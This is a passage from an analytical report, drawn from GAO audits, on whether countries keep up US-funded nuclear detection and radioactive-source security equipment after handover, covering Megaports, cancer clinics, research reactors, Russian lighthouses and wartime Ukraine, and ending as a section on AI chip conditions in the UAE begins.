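The clearest warnings about what would happen after handover were predictions. NNSA officials expected Bangladesh, Djibouti and Kenya to need more than their three years of help. Officials in all five countries that GAO visited had trouble finding, keeping or paying staff. The same terminal company official doubted that countries would keep scanning without the programme, because they would lose their diplomatic reason for it. His company was already working out the cost of removing the equipment. Terminal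 companies want containers to move quickly, so he may have been describing what his industry would prefer. But his reasoning is plausible, because containers can still pass through when the monitors stop working.

NNSA measured success by counting the ports where it had installed equipment, whether or not anyone used it, so its count would not have revealed such a lapse. The 42 ports in the 2012 total included Southampton in England, where NNSA had ended operations in June 2010.

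### Seizures, Rotterdam and the case against more ports

Hosts used the equipment to find radioactive material. According to NNSA, 13 countries had reported about 155 interdictions by 2012. Spanish customs officers caught improperly discarded medical isotopes, and officers in Jamaica stopped contaminated scrap metal. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Belgium intercepted 15 contaminated containers from Japan. These finds protected public health and showed that officers sometimes followed an alarm through to the end. However, none of the examples GAO gave from the ports involved material for a nuclear bomb, and there is no way to tell from the number of seizures what the monitors missed.

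Rotterdam is the best example of a host that took over willingly. NNSA ran a pilot project at one of the port's four terminals, and by March 2005 the Dutch government had decided to pay for equipment at the other three. The Dutch later replaced the four American monitors with more than 40 of their own so that they could scan all imports and exports. Protection had grown even though none of the original equipment remained. The Netherlands could afford this, and it had committed its own money more than two years before the planned handover in October 2007. Spain also bought scanning equipment for six more seaports after Fukushima. NNSA said that 19 countries had bought their own detectors or shown interest in doing so, but some of those countries may not have bought any.

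The White House nevertheless proposed to cut the Megaports budget by 85% in fiscal year 2013, from $132.7 million to $19.6 million. The remaining money would mostly sustain existing ports. NNSA broke off negotiations with 17 countries and cancelled installations in five others. It also decided to pay for some countries' maintenance up to three years in advance to keep its promises to them.

Staff at the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, explained the cut to GAO by arguing that NNSA had already equipped many of the most important ports, so each new one would add less. They also said that terrorists could shield nuclear material or use another port, and that NNSA had difficulty checking how a sovereign country used the equipment after the transfer. The office preferred to spend scarce money on programmes that secured or removed nuclear material at its source.

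The argument about important ports could be challenged. Of the 45 ports that NNSA had finished or was finishing, only 27 were among the 100 most attractive to smugglers in its own model. Twelve of the top 100 were in China, which had agreed to equip one. But NNSA could not install monitors where a government refused them, so a bigger budget would not necessarily have filled the most important gaps. NNSA's later planning also partly supported the budget office's position. When NNSA ran the model again in August 2014, it identified five more ports as priorities, fewer than the 55 it had once intended to add.

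### The programme by 2016

In a January 2015 reorganisation, NNSA renamed the Second Line of Defense the Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence programme. It now covered seaports as well as land borders, airports and other crossings. GAO audited the programme in 2016 and found detectors in place at 575 sites in 53 countries. Host countries were paying for upkeep at 453, or 79%. They were paying at 35 of 45 former Megaports.

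The Russian sites inflate the overall figure. About 45% of the sites were in Russia, and NNSA listed them as handed over in fiscal year 2013. After cooperation broke down in 2014, NNSA no longer knew the condition of any of them. If 45% of the 575 sites were Russian and all of them were in the total of 453, hosts elsewhere were paying at about 194 of 316 sites, or 61%.

Even this lower figure shows only who paid, and a host can pay for a maintenance contract while its officers ignore the alarms. But NNSA had improved its checks since 2012. Before a handover, the host had to show, among other things, that it could run the equipment, train its own instructors and manage spare parts. NNSA staff visited sites to watch how officers dealt with alarms. They also had a method for assessing countries after handover, but GAO found the programme had set no goals for that period.

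The date for finishing the handovers kept slipping. In its budget request for fiscal year 2013, NNSA expected to complete them in 2017, but three years later it expected to finish in 2023. Some causes were outside its control. Fighting in Ukraine had destroyed 29 monitors, and a government reorganisation in another country delayed the handover of 15 sites by a year or more. Officials also told GAO that a few countries might never be able to take over completely because they were too poor or lacked trained staff.

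Staff turnover could quickly undo years of contact with a partner government, and an agreement is of limited use if the only people who understand it have left. In one country, GAO's team interviewed the director of the agency that worked with NNSA and learned the next day that he had lost his post. His successor knew little about the programme at first, though American officials soon gained his support.

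Hosts also faced the cost of eventually replacing their portal monitors. This cost was not apparent during the transition period, because the three years of maintenance covered repairs. In 2013 NNSA set up a group to help partners estimate when they would need replacements and how much these would cost. By the time of the audit, the group had held preliminary talks with two countries. One senior foreign official praised the programme but feared that his government would not provide enough money for upkeep because of other domestic needs.

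The audit contained stronger evidence of benefit than the one in 2012. GAO's staff visited 19 sites in Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Georgia, which again were not a representative sample. Police in one of the three countries described 21 smuggling cases over ten years, with more than 50 convictions. Many of the cases involved American equipment and training, and in one, officers seized weapons-grade uranium. In another case, the monitors helped without sounding an alarm. Two men with caesium-137, which could be used in a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material, took a longer and harder route to avoid the monitors at a border crossing, and officers caught them trying to enter the country illegally. These accounts come from the agencies that received the equipment, which had an interest in keeping American support, although convictions are harder to exaggerate than general praise.

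GAO did not name the country, so it is unclear how many of the seizures came after a handover. Of the three, only Georgia had taken over all its sites by then. The 2016 audit also cannot show how many detectors still work today. NNSA planned to request another $809 million for the programme for fiscal years 2017 to 2021, so it evidently did not expect its partners to manage alone soon.

### Two American comparisons

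The same kind of equipment has lasted well in the United States, where no handover took place. DHS began planning to replace its whole fleet of portal monitors in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, as the oldest approached the end of their expected lives. It dropped the plan after the studies mentioned earlier suggested that the monitors could last much longer. According to GAO, nearly 100% of them were still operational in September 2016.

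DHS decided to replace only some of the monitors, mainly because harmless cargo was setting off so many alarms that officers spent much of their time clearing them. It planned to put about 120 monitors with better alarm settings on the Canadian border and to buy between 150 and 250 improved models for busy ports. Foreign customs officers who skip second scans also get many harmless alarms. If their monitors produced fewer, they could follow up a larger share of alarms without holding up the port.

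The American fleet suggests that portal monitors can last well beyond a three-year transition period. A single owner ran the monitors and could ask Congress for money every year. But a monitor can be operational and still be unable to detect a threat.

A second programme, Securing the Cities, operates within the United States. DHS gives state and local agencies radiation detectors and training for up to five years, after which they must support themselves. According to a GAO audit summarised by HSToday, a homeland security news site, five cities had spent $144.8 million by the end of June 2018, including $94.5 million on detection equipment. DHS required each city to submit a plan naming possible sources of later funding, but it had not enforced the requirement.

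Officials in all five cities expected funding problems that would weaken their ability to detect radioactive material. Several said they could not count on local budgets or other federal grants. Officials in two countries had raised similar worries in the Megaports audit. The samples are too small to show that American cities were worse prepared than foreign ports, and the auditors may not have asked the same questions. But the cities faced no language barrier or diplomatic quarrel with the provider, and they had a far richer country behind them. Their difficulty came from the grants, which gave a city a large sum for equipment but left its council to find money each year to guard against a threat that most residents would never see.

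This evidence also concerns what might happen. The auditors warned that the cities' detection programmes could deteriorate but did not report that any had. The officials were talking about money they still hoped to receive, so they had a reason to sound worried.

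## Hospitals, research reactors and laboratories

A hospital that treats cancer with radiation may own radioactive cobalt that a terrorist could use in a dirty bomb, but it has to pay for alarms and guards from the same budget as patient care. Institutes that run small research reactors are in a similar position. The United States has paid for security at hundreds of these sites, and auditors visited some soon after the work was done.

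The cobalt comes as a *sealed source*, which is radioactive material in a metal capsule. Other sealed sources irradiate food and blood or help companies drill for oil. In a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, caesium powder from a single source in a cancer-treatment machine killed four people and badly contaminated 85 houses. More than 8,000 people asked for tests to prove they were not contaminated. An official from Brazil's nuclear agency put the damage at about $36 million.

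### Alarms for cancer clinics

In 2002, after the September 2001 attacks raised fears of a dirty bomb, NNSA set up a programme to protect radioactive sources abroad. It began in the former Soviet Union and expanded to the rest of the world in 2003. In a January 2007 audit, GAO reported that the programme had finished work at 368 sites in 41 countries. Hospitals and cancer clinics made up 256 of the sites, or about 70%.

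The standard package consisted of stronger doors and windows, motion sensors, alarms, cameras, and a keypad or card reader at the entrance. It typically cost $10,000 to $20,000 for a medical site. Staff at the American national laboratories that did the work told GAO that NNSA had equipped so many clinics because they were quick and cheap to secure. NNSA measured its progress by the number of sites it had secured, much as it counted ports in the Megaports programme. A clinic with one machine holding 10,000 curies (a measure of radioactivity) therefore counted the same as a waste store, which could hold up to 3 million.

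Some of the hosts did not see the need for the equipment. Staff who ran the machines in Lithuania and Poland said that stealing the cobalt would take more than one skilled and determined intruder, who would risk dangerous exposure to radiation. Even if they were right about the difficulty, people who think an alarm is unnecessary are unlikely to press for its repair. NNSA officials said that winning over medical and security staff was a constant challenge.

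### Faults in the first few years

GAO staff visited sites in Georgia, Lithuania, Poland and Russia for the audit. NNSA had been installing equipment only since fiscal year 2003, so most of it should still have been under a three-year warranty. The table lists some of the problems GAO saw or heard about. The last column is an inference from GAO's descriptions.

| Problem | Place | Would a maintenance contract have solved it? |
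|---|---|---|
| Alarm cable on a cobalt machine broken for almost a month | Cancer clinic, Lithuania | Yes, with a quick repair |
| Motion detector disabled at least three times in about a year by the radiation in the room | Research facility, Poland | Only if the contractor chose a different detector |
| Large holes in the roof of a store after a storm | Georgia | Not if it covered only security equipment |
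| Working surveillance monitors switched off for several days | Medical site, Georgia | No |
| More than 50 staff with the door code to a source | Medical site, country not named | No |
| Steel security doors with the hinges on the outside | Bulgaria | No, the contractor had to refit them |

The broken cable was the most serious fault at the clinic. An NNSA security specialist called it the most important feature the programme had installed there, because it set off an alarm if anyone tampered with the part of the machine that held the cobalt. NNSA later had it repaired as part of its checks. Those checks also caught many of the contractors' mistakes, but they depended on American staff continuing to visit.

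The door codes show that little of the problem was technical. In at least three former Soviet countries, sites had never changed the factory code. In about 15 countries, staff had copied codes onto checklists that unauthorised colleagues could easily read. A site could have fixed either problem in an afternoon at almost no cost.

Some hospitals also moved a source to another room or stopped using it after NNSA had fitted the alarms. NNSA then had to pay for a second set or accept that the first did little good. This happened because the hospitals reorganised their work without treating the source's location as a security matter, not because anyone had broken or neglected anything. The "control of changes" element in NNSA's work in Russia was meant to prevent this kind of problem.

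In poorer countries, the alarms also relied on services that the programme did not provide. Frequent power cuts in Nicaragua and Tanzania weakened the systems, and neither country had backup power for them. In Ecuador and El Salvador, limited telephone access meant that an alarm might not reach the guards immediately. The arrangement was better at one site in Lithuania, where the police were about 30 minutes away but could watch the site from their station day and night, using equipment that NNSA had paid for.

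### Upkeep after the warranty

NNSA's contracts covered maintenance and spare parts for three years, after which the host had to pay. NNSA had no plan beyond that. It had not set a completion date for each country or worked out how hosts would find the money, and a senior official told GAO that planning for upkeep was the host's responsibility. But hospital administrators said they could not easily estimate maintenance costs because NNSA had not given them that information.

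NNSA expected to spend an average of $40,000 per country per year during the warranty, or roughly $4,500 per site, since each country had about nine sites. That yearly amount is between a fifth and a half of the price of a typical clinic's equipment. A hospital's own bill would probably be lower, because NNSA's figure included an annual visit by an American team and covered some larger sites. Still, administrators in three countries said their budgets were already strained and they could not be sure of finding the money. GAO did not publish any hospital's budget, so how large the cost would be relative to a hospital's income is unknown.

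The NNSA officials who ran the projects were confident that hosts would keep the equipment working in only 25% of the countries. They thought Bangladesh and Tajikistan, for example, were unlikely to do so. The officials knew the sites, but GAO did not check their forecast by following a group of hospitals after the equipment warranties ended.

Even the three years of American support were uncertain. NNSA cut the programme's annual budget from $38 million in fiscal year 2003 to $24 million in 2006, as it shifted money to securing plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Officials feared that further cuts could leave them unable to pay for existing warranties, though at $40,000 for each of 41 countries these would have cost only about $1.6 million a year, or 7% of the 2006 budget.

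GAO recommended a long-term plan, and NNSA responded with new internal guidance in July 2007 and February 2010. According to GAO's follow-up, the guidance called for sites to commit staff and money, keep spare parts readily available and test their equipment. NNSA also found that it had underestimated the cost, and its projection for an average radiological site rose from $92,000 to $177,000. Part of the increase may reflect stronger protection. NNSA had first planned for a single intruder with a handgun and an accomplice inside, but by late 2006 it was planning for six intruders with automatic weapons and explosives.

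GAO marked all its recommendations as implemented, relying on the guidance and on what NNSA told it. This is good evidence that NNSA had started to plan for upkeep, but not that a clinic's alarm still worked in its fourth year. NNSA told Congress in testimony that it had completed upgrades at more than 500 sites, a figure that also counts installations.

After the Americans left, national regulators could in principle have kept pressing hospitals to maintain security, by inspecting them and making security a condition of owning a radioactive source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets guidelines for nuclear security, estimated that as many as 110 countries lacked adequate regulation of sources in 2003. NNSA's programme had spent only about 2% of its money on helping countries regulate them. Its director acknowledged that the equipment would probably have had a more lasting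 effect with stronger regulators. Congress later gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission $2.15 million in fiscal year 2008 to help countries regulate sources.

### Research reactors

Research reactors are usually much smaller than those in power stations, but about 165 of them still used highly enriched uranium in 2009. A separate NNSA programme covered 22 reactors in 16 countries. By August 2009 the NNSA had improved security at 18 of them for about $8 million, and it planned to spend another $6 million before it stopped installing equipment in 2010.

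The guards at these reactors were there to watch alarms and cameras from a fortified room and call for help. They were not expected to defeat armed intruders alone, so security depended on outside police arriving in time and knowing what to do.

For a September 2009 report, GAO visited reactors in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Romania and Serbia. NNSA had finished its upgrades at four of the five. The reactors generally met the IAEA's guidelines, but GAO found weaknesses at four. Two had never held an exercise with outside forces, and one of these had no formal plan for an attempted theft. Staff at one reactor did not search visitors before letting them into restricted areas, and staff at another did not search vehicles. One reactor did not check the backgrounds of people who worked near nuclear material, and its country had no laws to ensure that nuclear sites were secure.

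Most of these weaknesses concerned staff practices rather than equipment. Searching visitors takes staff time every day, and an exercise occupies both guards and police for a day. NNSA had concentrated on equipment, and the further improvements it planned at three of the reactors were again items such as cameras, locks and backup power. The same programme helped research reactors in the United States with planning and exercises, so NNSA evidently knew how to provide such help.

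These findings do not show that security had declined. GAO did not report that staff at any of the reactors had stopped searching visitors. The upgrades may have left these weaknesses in place from the start, in which case better maintenance would not have helped.

NNSA's reasoning about pool covers was also inconsistent. Reactors often store fuel in pools of water, and covers weighing hundreds of kilograms can slow a thief because he needs a crane to move them. Officials at one reactor asked NNSA to replace wooden doors about an inch thick, but NNSA declined because heavy concrete covers already protected the fuel. At another reactor, GAO found that staff were not using the covers, and NNSA officials said the covers there were not part of the security system. If NNSA relies on covers instead of steel doors, someone needs to check that the covers are in place.

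Some hosts were slow to accept help, so the protection they were offered had not been installed and could not lapse. In one country that GAO visited, work was delayed by up to four years. The government took two years to decide whether to accept American money, then more time to approve the design and let contractors onto the site. As early as 2002, NNSA had identified some of the weaknesses that remained in 2009. Another government had refused repeated offers over nine years.

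### The planned sustainability pilots

NNSA bought maintenance contracts for newer equipment and for reactors whose operators could not afford upkeep. In return, the host had to promise in writing to pay for upkeep once the contract ended, although NNSA would consider extensions. At one reactor, NNSA planned to spend $378,000 on upkeep over several years, in addition to $1.41 million for past and planned upgrades. Some hosts contributed from the start, such as the Czech government, which put $800,000 into security at one of its reactors.

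American specialists also visited the reactors periodically. Experts from Sandia National Laboratories, which designed many of the systems, told GAO that nothing could replace these visits for checking that equipment worked. But NNSA had no specific plans to continue them after 2010.

Instead, NNSA began working with the IAEA on a sustainability programme and gave the agency $550,000 and an expert's services. The IAEA would help operators maintain and test equipment, follow security procedures and make agreements with outside police. It would also help governments improve their laws and inspections. The agency planned to try this at three reactors in 2009, evaluate the results, and possibly extend it in 2010 to every reactor in NNSA's programme that still had highly enriched uranium.

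It is unclear what became of the three pilots. In its follow-up, GAO recorded that NNSA had started a long-term sustainability programme with the IAEA to help many countries with reactors, but it did not name the pilot reactors or give any results. GAO was more specific about the weaknesses from the 2009 audit, reporting that NNSA had improved security at the reactors in Serbia, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and had worked with the Czechs and Serbs on how guards and outside forces would respond. It is encouraging that NNSA came back and fixed problems after an auditor had pointed them out, but this is little evidence of how the hosts would have managed alone.

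The IAEA evidently still considered upkeep difficult when it set up a research project on the subject. The project's description, *Nuclear Security for Research Reactors and Associated Facilities*, attributes the difficulty to reactors' varied purposes, settings, funding and staffing.

### Biological laboratories

Laboratories that donors build for work on dangerous diseases probably have a similar problem, judging by their design. A high-containment laboratory uses fans to draw air inwards and filters to clean it before it leaves. Staff handle infectious samples inside biosafety cabinets, which have their own fans and filters. Specialist technicians normally test the cabinets and filters at least once a year, because users may not be able to see a leak in a filter.

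A biosafety cabinet can fail open. If a donor stops paying for its annual test, the fan may keep running and staff can go on diagnosing patients. Closing the laboratory whenever a certificate expired would make it fail closed, but a health ministry might be reluctant to enforce such a rule during an outbreak, when it most needed the diagnostic results.

This is an inference from the equipment, not a finding about any donor-built laboratory. There is also reason to expect laboratories to do better than hospitals with cobalt machines. Fans and filters protect the people who work beside them, so staff have a personal interest in maintaining them, whereas a burglar alarm on a cobalt machine mostly protects strangers. Staff would not have the same interest in a laboratory's locks, cameras and sample inventories, which guard against theft.

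### Removing the hazard

If hosts don't reliably maintain security measures, the provider can try to remove the material that needs protecting. GAO concluded in 2009 that the most effective improvement at research reactors would be to convert them to low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb, and return the old fuel to the country that supplied it. By then, NNSA's work had led to the conversion of 57 reactors and the removal of all highly enriched uranium from 46 reactor sites.

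The reactor with the thin wooden doors was one of those that returned its fuel. Its doors were no stronger afterwards, but it no longer held material that a thief could use in a bomb. Removing material could also be quicker than protecting it. Two governments would not accept security upgrades until they had reached other nuclear agreements with the United States. By then, NNSA judged that designing and installing new systems would take too long given the terrorist threat in those areas, so it decided to remove the uranium instead.

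A reactor converted to low-enriched uranium still needs security, because a saboteur could release radioactivity from it. For this reason, NNSA also paid for security upgrades at four reactors in Indonesia and Peru that used low-enriched uranium. Conversion can also have drawbacks for the host. Many operators had originally switched to highly enriched uranium because it lasted longer, was cheaper over time and allowed experiments that the older fuels could not support. Scientists had to develop better low-enriched fuels before some of these reactors could convert.

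The work is also slow. A later GAO report listed the Department of Energy's targets for 2014 to 2019, which included removing or disposing of another 1,029 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium and converting 27 more foreign facilities. In the meantime, the remaining material needed guarding. GAO also recommended that US officials visit sites that held key quantities of US nuclear material and had not been inspected for at least five years.

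Russia's lighthouses provide the most detailed evidence on removing radioactive sources. The Soviet Union used strontium-90 generators to power many of them, as well as remote weather stations. Each generator contained between 25,000 and 250,000 curies, far more than a hospital's cobalt machine. In its January 2007 audit, GAO estimated that 317 of about 1,049 generators in Russia had been removed, leaving 732. The United States had paid for 132 of the removals, and Norway, France and Russia for the rest.

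Removing and replacing a generator in Russia's Far East cost about $72,000 on average. An alarm cost about $5,000, plus $8,000 for a regional base station. NNSA had fitted alarms to 44 generators as a temporary measure. Unlike American portal monitors, these alarms sent regular signals by satellite, and any interruption set off the alarm, so a breakdown would not go unnoticed. But somebody still had to travel to a remote coast to find out what had happened.

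Removing the remaining 732 generators at $72,000 each would have cost about $53 million, more than twice the programme's entire budget for 2006. Russia was also short of transport containers and secure storage, and nobody had a complete list of the generators because the records had disappeared when the Estonian manufacturer closed. The expected completion date had already slipped from 2014 to 2021.

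Removal also moves the hazard to another place, which then needs protection. The Georgian store with holes in its roof contained generators of this kind. Ukraine had gathered all 13 of its recovered generators at one waste site, but NNSA had not finished upgrades at any of the country's five waste sites, partly because Ukrainian officials had denied access to some of them. One store is easier to guard than 13 scattered generators, but a failure there exposes all of them at once. Removal also requires transport, which IAEA officials told GAO was the most vulnerable stage in handling radioactive sources.

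The lighthouses also still needed power. Russia's defence ministry refused to approve more removals without a workable replacement, and solar panels alone were not enough in the far north, where there is little daylight for four or five months a year. Solar panels and alarms both need upkeep, but whoever runs the lighthouse has a stronger reason to repair a failed panel, because the light goes out, than a failed alarm on a strontium generator, which does not affect the light.

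A hospital could similarly replace its cobalt machine with a linear accelerator, which produces radiation from electricity and contains no cobalt to steal. As with the solar panel, the hospital would have a strong reason to keep it working, because doctors could not treat their patients without it. But in a country with frequent power cuts, the more secure machine would also mean more interruptions to patients' treatment.

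## Nuclear security equipment in wartime Ukraine

Russia ended its nuclear security cooperation with the United States in 2014, but Ukraine has continued to ask for American help. The difficulty in Ukraine has been planning a handover during a war. In 2016 GAO reported that NNSA expected Ukraine to take over the radiation detectors in fiscal year 2018. In GAO's June audit, *Ukraine* (2025), NNSA's estimate for the detectors at border crossings was 2028. By these estimates, the handover was two years away in 2016 and three years away in 2025, though the two dates may not cover the same detectors because NNSA had installed more in the meantime.

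Ukraine has 35 sites with nuclear or radioactive material. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, these sites included four working nuclear power stations with 15 reactors. Russia now controls the Zaporizhzhia station, which has six of those reactors, and Ukraine's nuclear operator, Energoatom, runs the other nine. The country also has two research reactors and several stores for radioactive sources.

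### What NNSA had provided by 2022

Before the invasion, NNSA had installed radiation detectors at about 90 official points of entry and supplied 18 mobile detection systems. It had improved security at 83 buildings that held radioactive material, moved disused radioactive sources from 11 sites into secure storage, and replaced sources at three sites with non-radioactive technology. NNSA spent about $116 million on this and related work in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, about two-thirds of it on detecting smugglers.

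It is unclear how well Ukraine maintained earlier American equipment. GAO wrote in 2025 that the history of this assistance had raised questions about NNSA's plans for handing over responsibility, but its public report gives no examples of equipment that Ukraine had maintained or neglected. NNSA still listed Ukraine as in the transition period in 2016, so at least some of the detectors had American support, and there is little evidence of how Ukraine would have managed alone, even in peacetime.

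### Destruction, occupation and neglect

The programme had already lost equipment to the fighting that began in 2014. Officials at American national laboratories told GAO for its 2016 audit that the Ukrainian government no longer operated 84 of the portal monitors NNSA had installed. They said 55 were in Russian-occupied Crimea and 29 had been destroyed in the fighting. Since these figures add up to 84, the destroyed monitors were probably all outside Crimea, and those in Crimea may still have worked.

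The destroyed monitors were worth $3.9 million, or about $134,000 each, according to Defense Daily's *Ukraine Conflict Destroyed $3.9 Million in U.S. Nuclear Smuggling Detection Equipment*. NNSA had no plans to replace them because the regions were still disputed, but it planned to install detectors elsewhere. This was reasonable, since a new monitor near the front line might not have survived long, and smugglers' routes may have changed with the fighting.

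Destruction, occupation and neglect all leave gaps in detection, but they need different remedies. More money for upkeep would not have saved a monitor from shelling. A monitor in occupied territory may not need repair, but its alarms now go to a different government, which may not respond to them. The United States can respond by placing detectors on routes out of the occupied area. In cases of neglect, Ukraine still controls the site but lacks the money or staff to keep the equipment working. Better planning for the handover could help prevent neglect but could do little about destruction or occupation.

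War can also lead to neglect. In 2016 NNSA officials described two other partner countries with a major conflict just outside their borders. Both governments were concentrating their money on military security and coping with an influx of refugees, so they gave less attention to nuclear smuggling. NNSA gave them more time before the handover. Ukraine has been under far greater strain since 2022, but there is no public count of Ukrainian detectors that are idle for lack of money for repairs or staff.

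There is also no public count of detectors lost to the fighting since 2022. GAO described Ukraine's loss of regulatory control in occupied areas and damage to buildings that held radioactive material, and put further details in a classified annex. NNSA has paid to "sustain and salvage" portal monitors throughout the country, so some had presumably been damaged or needed moving. The figure of 84 is ten years old and probably too low now, because Russia has since occupied more territory.

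### What the emergency money paid for

Congress gave NNSA $161.3 million for Ukraine in two laws in September and December 2022. Of this, $110.3 million (about 68%) went to the agency's counterterrorism office, which had not run routine programmes in Ukraine before. The office trained Ukrainian teams to respond to nuclear incidents and set up sensors that could detect a release of radiation from a distance. It also helped provide emergency diesel generators for nuclear power stations and bought high-performance computers for US laboratories. Ukraine will not have to maintain those computers, so the $161.3 million overstates the value of the equipment it may take over.

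Another $49 million went to NNSA programmes already working in Ukraine. They repaired portal monitors, installed new ones at new border crossings, and bought handheld and mobile detectors for the police, the National Guard and the emergency services. They also monitored war damage to buildings containing radioactive sources, partly because the invasion had disrupted data links from these sites. The remaining $2 million supported the IAEA's work in Ukraine.

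Other providers were also sending equipment. From the invasion to the end of 2023, the US State Department committed $54 million and the Defense Department $44.9 million to nuclear and radiological work in Ukraine. The IAEA arranged 84 deliveries to 23 Ukrainian agencies. In the earlier detection programmes, the United States had lost track of handheld devices that several of its agencies had given away. This time NNSA set up a task force to coordinate the work, and the American agencies held weekly calls. That should help, but it is unclear from the public audit whether anyone keeps a single list of the equipment.

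### Who is to take over

The table shows the main efforts that NNSA had handed over or planned to hand over when GAO published its audit. GAO left out details of the planned handovers because NNSA considered them sensitive.

| Effort | Ukrainian body | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting forensic evidence after a nuclear incident | 17 regional and two national teams | Completed, after a final training event in August 2024 |
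| Training local leaders for nuclear emergencies | A training partner, not named | Completed in January 2025 |
| Air sampler and instruments for identifying radioactive particles | State Space Agency | Full responsibility expected after one year of operation, which was due to begin by March 2025 |
| Portal monitors at border crossings, with training | Border guards, who already use them | 2028 |
| Security and transport for radioactive sources | Not named | When the war ends or security stabilises |
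| Sensors for detecting a release of radiation | Not named | When the war ends or security stabilises |

The two completed handovers involved skills and teaching materials. Most of what remains is equipment spread across a country at war, which will need spare parts and technicians, so the early successes are a poor guide to the rest. The evidence for those successes also comes from NNSA itself, because GAO did not assess how the agency had planned the handovers.

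NNSA had also handed over management of data from some of its radiation sensors, along with 30 three-year user licences. If the licences began when NNSA trained the users in November 2024, they will expire in late 2027, and someone will have to pay for new ones.

The host agency may also change when the war ends. NNSA officials told GAO that under martial law they were working with different agencies from the ones that would be responsible in peacetime. An agency that has learned to run a system could therefore have to hand it over to another, possibly after NNSA has left.

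### How GAO checked the spending

GAO worked on the audit from September 2023 to April 2025. It reviewed budgets, plans and contracts, interviewed American and Ukrainian officials, and obtained written answers from Ukrainian agencies through the State Department. To see how NNSA guarded against fraud, GAO examined eight of the agency's largest Ukraine contracts that involved subcontractors. The eight contracts were not a representative sample.

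Under Department of Energy guidance, the department's offices were to assess their fraud risks once a year. Under GAO's standards, they should also reassess those risks when a programme or the conditions around it change. NNSA was starting new work in wartime Ukraine, often could not inspect deliveries in person, and had less than three months to commit the first $35 million, but it did not separately assess the fraud risk of this work. Its officials said that the department's guidance did not specify when to reassess fraud risk, and that the contractors handling most of the money were responsible for managing that risk.

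Individual contracts had checks. Argonne National Laboratory, which bought generators for the power stations, sent an official to the supplier's premises before awarding the contract. It later asked for photographs and certificates showing that the generators had arrived and been installed properly. The company that supplied radiation detectors had to provide proof of every purchase. GAO was concerned that nobody had worked out whether such checks were enough for the programme as a whole. It did not report finding fraud in the Ukraine work.

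These checks matter for the handover too, because the war makes it hard to tell whether equipment still works. A photograph of a detector with its serial number is reasonable evidence that it reached the right place, but not that it still works a year later. Repeated inspections may be possible in some areas. From April to June 2026, the State Department's export control office checked about 450 donated items at 16 locations in five regions, according to a quarterly report by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American spending on the war. The report's examples included night-vision devices and X-ray units, but no radiation detectors.

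### The dispute over planning

NNSA was already assessing whether its Ukrainian partners could manage alone. Every quarter, its smuggling detection team answered five yes-or-no questions about whether a partner agency:

- had written procedures
- followed them consistently
- trained its staff
- maintained its equipment
- regularly evaluated how well the system worked

These questions overlap with the seven elements NNSA had used in Russia, but none is about money. The programme for radioactive sources used a longer list, with 47 questions about the country and 38 about each site. One of its criteria was whether the site was paying costs that NNSA used to cover. The public audit does not include the answers to either set of questions.

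GAO objected that NNSA had no formal transition plans and had not written down how it would use these assessments. If the border guards had trained staff but were not maintaining their monitors, NNSA might postpone the handover, pay for a repair contract or go ahead anyway, and Ukrainian officials would have no document showing which to expect.

NNSA officials replied that the war made firmer planning difficult. They did not know how long it would last, what nuclear threats would remain afterwards or what Ukraine could afford. They had talked with Ukrainian partners about handing over emergency preparedness work but felt unable to be more definite. GAO accepted that the timing was uncertain but answered that NNSA could adapt a written plan as conditions changed, and that the plan would make clear to both sides what Ukraine needed to do before American support ended.

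GAO and NNSA had a similar disagreement in 2016. Officials in the detection programme said that changing threats and unsigned agreements made it hard to set timelines. GAO responded that a plan could include criteria for when changed conditions should alter the work. NNSA agreed to write a more detailed programme plan by the end of that fiscal year, but by 2025 it still had no formal transition plans for Ukraine.

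NNSA was right that any date for some of these handovers would have been largely a guess. A plan based on the wrong date or the wrong agency could also mislead Ukrainian officials drawing up budgets. But much of a transition plan does not depend on the date. NNSA can work out what a replacement sensor costs, how many technicians a border region needs and who should hold the spare parts while the war continues. Writing down the conditions for a handover would also show which ones are too vague. "When the security situation stabilises", for example, could mean a ceasefire to one official and a year without missile strikes to another.

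NNSA completed the plans for both programmes in September 2025, during the war, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. The plans include timelines and costs for each project, the Ukrainian partners' responsibilities, and ways to verify that the partners are meeting NNSA's requirements for sustaining the work. Their completion weakens NNSA's earlier argument that uncertainty prevented more definite planning. But, as with the hospital programme, GAO closed the recommendation based on documents, which do not show that the plans are realistic.

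The recommendation on fraud was still open in July 2026. The Department of Energy had promised to tell its offices to reassess the risk of fraud after significant changes to their programmes or working conditions. GAO wanted the guidance to mention new services as well.

### Work and funding in 2026

American work in Ukraine continued in mid-2026, and some of it was still expanding. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reported that between April and June, the Department of Energy installed radiation monitors at an important border crossing with Poland and looked into installing them at other crossings and seaports. The threat of Russian air strikes repeatedly stopped work and delayed these projects. Each new monitor also adds to the equipment Ukraine will eventually have to maintain.

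The department was still operating a nationwide network of radiation sensors in Ukraine. It had begun to discuss transferring part of its air-sampling network to "allied foreign partners", whom the inspector general did not name. If these partners are governments other than Ukraine's, Ukraine would still depend on outside help after the transfer.

There is some evidence that Ukrainian agencies can take over and improve donated systems during the war. The State Department paid for an electronic licensing system at Ukraine's export control service, which has since expanded it to cover the whole licensing process and automatic sanctions checks. But this account comes from the donor, and software in a government office is easier to maintain than monitors at a border under air attack.

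By 30 June 2026, the Department of Energy had committed about $838 million of the $843 million it had received since 2022 for the American response to the war, and had paid out $665 million. These figures cover the whole department, so they do not show how much NNSA has left. The inspector general listed no new money for the department's Ukraine work from the fiscal year 2025 or 2026 budgets. NNSA may still be paying for some of this work from its regular worldwide programmes, as it did before the invasion. If not, money for upkeep could run short before the planned handover of the border monitors in 2028, even at crossings that the fighting never reaches.

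## AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) can afford its own fences, guards and repairs, but it cannot make advanced AI chips. Since 2024, the US government and American companies have attached security conditions to supplying them. While portal monitors in Ukraine may stop working for lack of spare parts, the greater risk in the UAE is that a security condition expires, or that US officials drop it, and the data centre keeps running without it.

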